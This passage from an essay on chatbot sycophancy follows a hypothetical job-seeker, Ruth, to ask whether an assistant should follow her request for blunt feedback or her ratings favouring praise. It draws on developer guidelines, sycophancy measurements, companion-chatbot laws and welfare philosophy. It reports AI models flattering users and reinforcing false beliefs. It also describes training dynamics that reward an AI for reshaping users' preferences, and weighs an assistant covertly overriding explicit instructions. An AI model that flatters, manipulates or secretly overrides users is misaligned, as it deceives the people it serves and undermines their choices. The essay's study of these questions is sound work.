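The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. But if the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. So if Ruth only wants a job, Claude can rewrite her letters every week. If she has said she wants to become a better writer, Claude should explain its changes, even if she would rather just paste in the new version. When someone depends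 on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Both companies therefore use something like reflective preference, but in different ways. In the Model Spec, a guess about what someone would think on reflection is mainly a reason to raise the matter with them. In the constitution, it also helps determine which kinds of reliance Claude should encourage. This could protect someone who would never think to ask for protection, but it depends more on Claude guessing correctly about a person it may have known for only a few minutes. The constitution tries to limit the risk of a wrong guess by treating paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

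### Whether models follow these documents

The documents describe the companies' aims. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and the 2025 edition contained the same admission.

The worst known failure is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that it was using test prompts to measure how well its models followed the Model Spec, but it hadn't tested the update for sycophancy.

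*SpecEval* (2025), which cites that case, tested the problem more widely. It checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. It used the developers' own models as judges. These judges may miss some failures because they share blind spots with models from the same company, but developers will find it hard to dismiss the failures their own models identify.

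The best published evidence that OpenAI has reduced flattery is the fall in sycophantic replies between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI measured itself. The Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout that period, so training against it probably made more difference than the wording of the rule. The problem remains, as GPT-5.3's reply about dating showed.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, released after the constitution, rarely over-praised people on economics but often did on moral reasoning. Without the same test on earlier models, we can't tell whether the constitution helped. The conversations Sharma and colleagues examined predate the constitution's publication, so they can't show its effect either.

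None of these measurements covers Ruth's situation, where a user's written request conflicts with their past ratings. This situation wouldn't be hard to test. A developer could give a model the instruction "no praise", add memories of a user who responds happily to compliments, and count how often the model compliments the user anyway.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft rulebook that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so nobody could measure how well a model followed it.

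### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could include a general assistant as well as an app sold as a virtual friend.

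Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

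An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The closest remaining provision is the three-hour reminder for minors, which interrupts long use but doesn't restrict whatever caused it.

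New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, is similar. It requires companies to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users that the companion isn't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours. These rules protect adults as well as minors.

Washington State's HB 2225, a bill from the 2026 session, comes much closer to addressing flattery. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, including excessive praise meant to create an emotional attachment or prolong use, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a young user tries to leave. A regulator would have to show the purpose of the praise, which could be difficult if it came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and nobody at the company had asked for it.

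The European Union's AI Act is broader in that it protects adults and covers every kind of AI system. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that deepened someone's delusions might meet that standard, but one that over-praised cover letters almost certainly wouldn't.

Ruth is an adult who knows she is talking to a machine. Under SB 243, a company could ignore her request for "no praise", count her extra visits as a success and train its next model on her ratings, as long as it had its crisis procedure in place.

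## Arguments for and against overriding what users choose

The law mostly leaves Ruth's case open, so a company has to decide for itself when it may go against what she asks for or what she seems to like. It can't avoid this decision, because any reply will go against either her request or her ratings. Philosophers and economists have long argued about similar conflicts in people who take drugs or save too little, and their arguments suggest four positions.

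| Position | What Ruth's chatbot does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her request | Stays blunt and leaves out praise | She may have misjudged how criticism affects her |
| Follow her behaviour | Praises her, because she rates praise higher and visits more after it | She may be giving in to something she wishes she could resist |
| Follow what she would endorse on reflection | Depends on what she would think if she knew how each style affects her | Nobody can observe that judgement directly |
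| Serve her welfare, whatever she prefers | Depends on which style does her more good | Someone else has to decide what counts as good for her |

If Ruth would be glad of blunt reviews and they get her interviews, every position except the second favours bluntness. If the reviews upset her so much that she stops applying, reflection and welfare both favour a gentler chatbot. Those two can also conflict, because Ruth might want the plain truth about her writing even if she knew it would only make her miserable.

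A company that aims at welfare also needs a theory of what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides these theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. On a hedonist theory, the pleasure Ruth gets from a compliment counts in its favour even if the compliment is false. On a desire theory, her welfare depends on what she wants. On an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge and achievement are good for her whether or not she wants them.

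The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, rejects the hedonist answer because people want real success and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of them. If he is right, a false compliment gives Ruth less than she thinks she is getting, however much she enjoys it.

### Whether a request deserves more weight than behaviour

Ruth's instruction may describe the person she would like to be. People admire those who can take criticism, and "be blunt" sounds more impressive than "please say something nice first". Harsanyi considers preferences like this spurious when people pretend to have them because they seem sophisticated, even if those people end up convincing themselves.

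This worry applies more to surveys than to settings. Someone answering a survey may want to impress whoever reads it, and the answer has no consequences for them. Ruth's instruction changes her own chats, and probably no one else will read it. But she can still fool herself, so her ratings may well predict what she will enjoy better than her instruction does.

But a request is a choice as well as evidence about what someone would enjoy. If a diner orders a salad, the waiter should bring it, even if he has noticed the diner looking longingly at someone else's chips. He may be right that the diner would enjoy the chips more, but the diner is entitled to choose. Ruth isn't making that kind of request when she gives ratings, and she may not even know that the company could treat them as a reason to ignore her instruction.

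This argument doesn't apply to every stated preference. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should be honest hasn't asked for a harsh review of her cover letter. An instruction can also matter somewhat less if the user has forgotten about it.

Harsanyi suggests a way to tell whether a wish is serious. An addict may decide after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and still give in whenever he feels the urge. Harsanyi would accept the wish to quit as the addict's real preference if he shows he means it, for example by seeking medical help. Ruth found the settings and wrote an instruction, which is a small sign of seriousness. It would be a much stronger sign if she put the instruction back after an update deleted it.

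### What Ruth would want on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. In his example, an unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to determine what he does. Frankfurt thought that people can identify with one of their conflicting desires and treat the other almost as an outside force. Ruth may similarly want compliments but not want that desire to determine the feedback she gets.

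This helps explain why a company can't just count the wishes it satisfies for a user. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* points out that someone who becomes addicted may fulfil many more desires than if they had stayed sober, without having a better life. One solution is to count only desires about a person's life as a whole. A chatbot could satisfy Ruth's wish for a compliment every day and still frustrate her wish not to depend on praise.

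Second-order desires can be mistaken too. Perhaps Ruth's parents taught her that needing encouragement is weak, and she would be happier if she stopped believing it. We could ask whether she wants to have her second-order desire, but we could ask the same about that third-order desire, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Harsanyi would correct the person's mistakes instead of ranking her desires. He distinguished manifest preferences, which show up in behaviour and may rest on errors, from true preferences, which a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He later called the two kinds actual and informed preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works best, but his informed preference is for medicine A.

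If Ruth liked the praising reviews because she believed them, she would be like Ron, and telling her that the letter is weak would change her preference. But she may know that the chatbot praises everybody and enjoy it anyway. In that case, more facts about the letter wouldn't settle what she truly prefers.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines a person advised by a fully informed version of himself. Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them unappealing.

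Lonnie-Plus says what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself. This distinction matters because Ruth-Plus would already know every flaw in Ruth's letter and have no use for any review. She could still see that Ruth needs one, and whether Ruth would act on harsh criticism or give up.

For Railton, facts about dehydration and about Lonnie make the clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those facts. A developer can investigate some facts of this kind without imagining an all-knowing user. It could, for example, give some applicants blunt reviews and others gentle ones, and see which group gets more interviews.

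### Whether the informed self exists and has authority

Even critics of Railton's approach accept that the problem it tries to solve is real. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants won't benefit her. But in a 1994 paper, Sobel argued that there may be no single informed self to consult.

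A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, summarises his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so their many informed selves may disagree. Ruth-Plus at 25, with a pile of rejections, might recommend encouragement, while Ruth-Plus at 50, after years of hiring people, might recommend bluntness. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh it.

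Sobel also argued that people can judge some ways of living only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser toughened by years of criticism might no longer be able to feel what encouragement is like for someone who hadn't been through that. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before living the next and gets all the memories back at the end. This adviser could still misjudge the lives, because suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it.

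In a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviews, Connie Rosati raised a similar doubt about whether such an adviser could exist. She argued that to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that the adviser would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference for either.

Rosati's other objection is that the informed adviser may have no authority over the person she advises. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, the adviser would need empathy. The tactless person, if she has none herself, may see no reason to care what this more sensitive version of herself wants. Ruth, who only wants a job, could make the same complaint if Ruth-Plus had come to love good prose and wanted her to spend a month on every letter.

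These objections are less damaging for a chatbot developer than for a philosopher trying to define what is good for people. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require full information. They might not apply to a theory that asks only what someone would want if she knew as much as she can know. The LessWrong post adds that a definition has to be right in every case, while a method of finding out what people value only has to be reasonably accurate. Choosing the tone of a cover-letter review is also a much smaller matter than choosing between two lives.

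Even a modest theory leaves open the question of authority. One answer is to let the actual person judge the advice. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. So if a chatbot has reason to think Ruth would be better off with some encouragement, it should tell her the reason. If she understands it and still wants bluntness, the company has little basis for claiming she really wants something else.

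The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a different objection. Many other economists treat odd choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent and its shell closely resemble the two-part user in the model of engagement.

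Suppose Ruth makes no mistakes. She knows that a compliment will give her a pleasant afternoon and that blunt criticism will slightly improve her letter. Logic doesn't determine how many pleasant afternoons a slightly better letter is worth, so she might answer differently on Sunday and Wednesday without reasoning badly on either day. She would then have no hidden preference to recover, and a company that claimed to have found one would be supplying its own view.

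Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics think. They work well for Ron, whose goal is clear and who is wrong about a single fact. A developer therefore has a strong case for correcting a user's factual mistakes, such as the belief that a weak letter is ready to send, but a much weaker case for deciding that her liking for praise is a mistake.

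### When the product changes what people want

A chatbot that people use every day can change what they choose, so following their behaviour may not be neutral, even if the company only gives them what they choose. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a developer that checks only whether users' preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a chatbot that respects its users from one that has shaped them into wanting what it provides.

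Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why training can favour shaping users. They write the total reward over a series of steps as

Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the AI does, and s_{t+1} is the situation that results. The symbol θ stands for the state of mind from which the person judges the step. If that state of mind can change, somebody has to decide which version of it to use.

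In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first one at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores zero. Converting him gives a total of −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so an AI trained to maximise Bob's total score over three or more steps will convert him, even if nobody designed it to manipulate him.

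The same could happen to Ruth. She might find the first compliments irritating, come to rely on them, and then rate them highly. Her later ratings would be sincere, but the company couldn't cite them as proof that it had only given her what she already wanted.

A developer could try training the chatbot to consider only the next reply, so that changing people slowly would earn it no reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't always help. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate reaction but loses the user's trust later, so a system trained only on immediate reactions will produce it. Training on longer-term effects would account for the lost trust, but it would also make slow manipulation more rewarding.

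They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find flaws in all of them. The table describes six.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by changing people into those who are easier to please |
| The person at the start | The AI can lock in early preferences that the person would have outgrown |
| The person at the end | Any influence succeeds if it leaves the person content |
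| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Judging a chatbot by the user's reactions at each moment resembles following their behaviour, and judging it by what they wanted at the start resembles following an old request. Following an old request can lock users into preferences they would have outgrown, which is a real objection to treating Ruth's instruction as permanent. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie likes while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them by himself.

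They compare ordinary training on human judgements to the third row, because people judge a reply after reading it. The model can then gain by persuading them that the reply was good, including through flattery.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that an AI could aim at what people would want if they knew more, but notes that some changes in values don't come from learning facts. If Ruth slowly comes to care less about writing well and more about feeling supported, neither version of her is better informed, so better information can't settle which one a chatbot should follow. We could average Ruth's wishes at different ages, but we would still have to decide how much each age counts.

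### Defaults, nudges and Mill

Most users never ask for a particular tone, but the company has to give them one. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* that institutions in general cannot avoid some paternalism, because people's preferences are often poorly formed and default rules and the framing of options inevitably influence their choices. They argue that institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The aim, in a phrase from their later book, is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

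They are right that a company can't avoid having a default, but it doesn't have to choose that default by deciding what is good for people. It could ask each new user to pick a style, or use the one most people pick after trying several. Once a user like Ruth has asked for something, the company no longer has to guess, so the argument from defaults gives it no reason to override her.

"As judged by themselves" also leaves open when people should judge. Ruth may think bluntness is good for her on Sunday but not on Wednesday. Sunstein distinguishes between people who know what they want, people who have trouble with self-control and people whose preferences are unclear. For unclear preferences, he suggests studying welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. That would suit the many users who have never thought about their chatbot's tone.

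John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him to do anything. People usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else and care more about the result. Mill did allow us to reason with people and try to persuade them. He also thought we could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river.

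Mill would presumably let a chatbot tell Ruth that some encouragement might help her. He would have more trouble with one that quietly softened its reviews after she asked for bluntness, because she isn't in danger and there is time to talk to her.

A company could reply that it isn't compelling anyone, since Ruth can switch to another chatbot. This argument works only if she knows what the company is doing. If it softens the reviews secretly, she has no chance to object, and she may wrongly take mild criticism as a sign that her letter is nearly perfect.

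Mill's claim about knowledge is weaker now. A company with data on millions of users may know better than Ruth how people tend to react to months of harsh feedback, though it knows much less about Ruth herself. The company therefore has good reason to tell her what it knows, but its data does little to justify deciding for her.

### Holding users to their own earlier instructions

People sometimes ask an assistant to overrule their later choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrides one of her instructions.

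Refusing Alice is still very different from a developer deciding that its users shouldn't eat fast food. Alice chose the goal and the restriction herself, and she expected to want to break it. A developer that banned fast food for everyone would have to defend its own view of how people should live, including to healthy users.

Ruth hasn't gone as far as Alice. She wrote "no praise, be blunt", but she didn't add "even if I beg". If she asks for a kind word on Wednesday, the chatbot should give her one, because giving an ordinary instruction doesn't mean promising never to change it. Companies could let users specify which instructions they want to be hard to undo.

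Those instructions would need limits, because the earlier self isn't always the wiser one, as Charlie's case shows. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A rule that Ruth could never undo would have the same fault to a lesser degree.

A delay could protect Ruth's plan without preventing her from changing it. In the earlier example of present bias, she no longer wanted bluntness on Wednesday because its 4 units of discomfort were immediate, while its 6 units of later benefit counted for only half. If any change to her instruction took effect the next day, her decision on Wednesday would affect only Thursday's review. The discomfort would then also count for half, so bluntness would be worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1, and she would leave it on.

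Now suppose she has learned that blunt reviews really cause her 8 units of discomfort. Even with the delay, bluntness is worth −½(8) + ½(6) = −1, so she switches it off. In this simple model, the delay keeps her from acting on a passing temptation but still lets her act on a change of mind based on experience. The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used the same kind of delay. Real people won't fit the model this neatly, and someone in distress shouldn't have to wait until morning for a gentler reply, so a company would need exceptions.

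### Why the developer is a poor judge

Even if a perfectly informed and well-meaning adviser would be right to override Ruth, it doesn't follow that a technology company should. The company can't observe what she would think on reflection, so it has to infer this from signals like ratings and surveys, and it can choose which signals to rely on.

A chatbot company also earns more if users keep using its product. If engagement is high, the company can argue that people's choices show what they want. If users complain about flattery but keep coming back, it can argue that they really value the warmth. Each argument might be sincere and even correct, but the company has a reason to find it convincing. Carroll and colleagues think that even a developer that cared only about its users would find it hard to avoid harmful influence, and that commercial pressure adds to the concern.

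Checking whether an override benefits the company is a partial safeguard. If a chatbot ignores Ruth's instruction and praises her, and she visits more as a result, we should want strong evidence that this is for her own good. A reminder to take a break is easier to trust because it may reduce how much people use the chatbot. But lower engagement doesn't prove good motives, since companies can also have selfish reasons for restrictions, such as avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity.

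A company that never overrode users' choices would still have influence, because it would choose the default and decide how to train on ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general-purpose assistant should meet a standard for good assistance that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than one the developer sets alone.

The paper suggests what such a standard might contain. A good assistant wouldn't assume that what someone wants in one part of their life applies to another, so it wouldn't be blunt with Ruth after a bereavement because of her instruction about job applications. When a choice was hard, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was best. It would also recognise that her values can take priority over an immediate request, while letting those values change.

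That last point could permit a lot of overriding if the assistant decided what Ruth's values were. It is much safer if the assistant has to raise the conflict with her. A negotiated standard also has the usual difficulties, including who takes part, and a majority could agree on rules about tone that suit her badly, though she could at least find out what the rules were and argue against them.

### Ways to find out what people would endorse

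Developers can't measure reflective preference directly, and trying to measure it can change it. Railton notes that just thinking about our preferences tends to affect which ones we then report. Asking Ruth whether she depends too much on praise might make her feel that she does. Developers can still get better evidence than an immediate thumbs-up.

**Delayed ratings.** A company could show Ruth a review a month later and ask whether she is glad the chatbot wrote it that way. By then she may know whether the application succeeded.

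Luck would affect Ruth's rating. Suppose blunt reviews raise an applicant's chance of an interview from 20% to 30%. Most people who got a blunt review would still get no interview, and some would blame the review. If people who get interviews give their review 5 out of 5 and everyone else gives it 2, blunt reviews will average 2.9 and gentle ones 2.6. The company could detect the benefit by randomly assigning large groups to blunt or gentle reviews and comparing the results, but it would learn very little from Ruth's rating alone.

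Delaying the rating also doesn't reveal successful deception. If the chatbot has convinced Ruth that her letters are brilliant and that employers are fools, she may be just as grateful a month later. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs tended to rate those chats well. A company could show Ruth an independent recruiter's opinion of her letters before asking for the rating. It would also have to follow up with people who had stopped using the chatbot, since those who remain are likely to be more satisfied.

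Ruth could use a blunt chatbot for two weeks and an encouraging one for two weeks, see how her drafts changed under each, and then choose one for the next few months. This resembles Mill's idea that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Ruth would need much less than Railton's full information, so this approach avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

Sobel's worry about experience still applies on a small scale, because two weeks of compliments could make the next two weeks of criticism feel harsher. The company should therefore vary the order. If most people chose whichever style they had tried last, the test would show that they had no settled preference. The company could also easily tilt the result by describing one style as "supportive" and the other as "harsh", so an outside group could write the descriptions.

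**Limits that users set for themselves.** A user could ask a chatbot not to praise her until Friday, or to warn her when she has asked for reassurance three times in an evening. If she keeps the limit after trying it, as most participants in the phone-use experiment did, that is good evidence that she endorses it, because she had repeated chances to drop it.

But when someone hasn't set a limit, the company can't conclude that she is happy with her habits. She may not know the option exists or may not have noticed a problem. Someone who has gradually come to depend on a chatbot's praise is also unlikely to ask for less of it, so it would help to offer the choice early, before the product has had much time to change what she wants.
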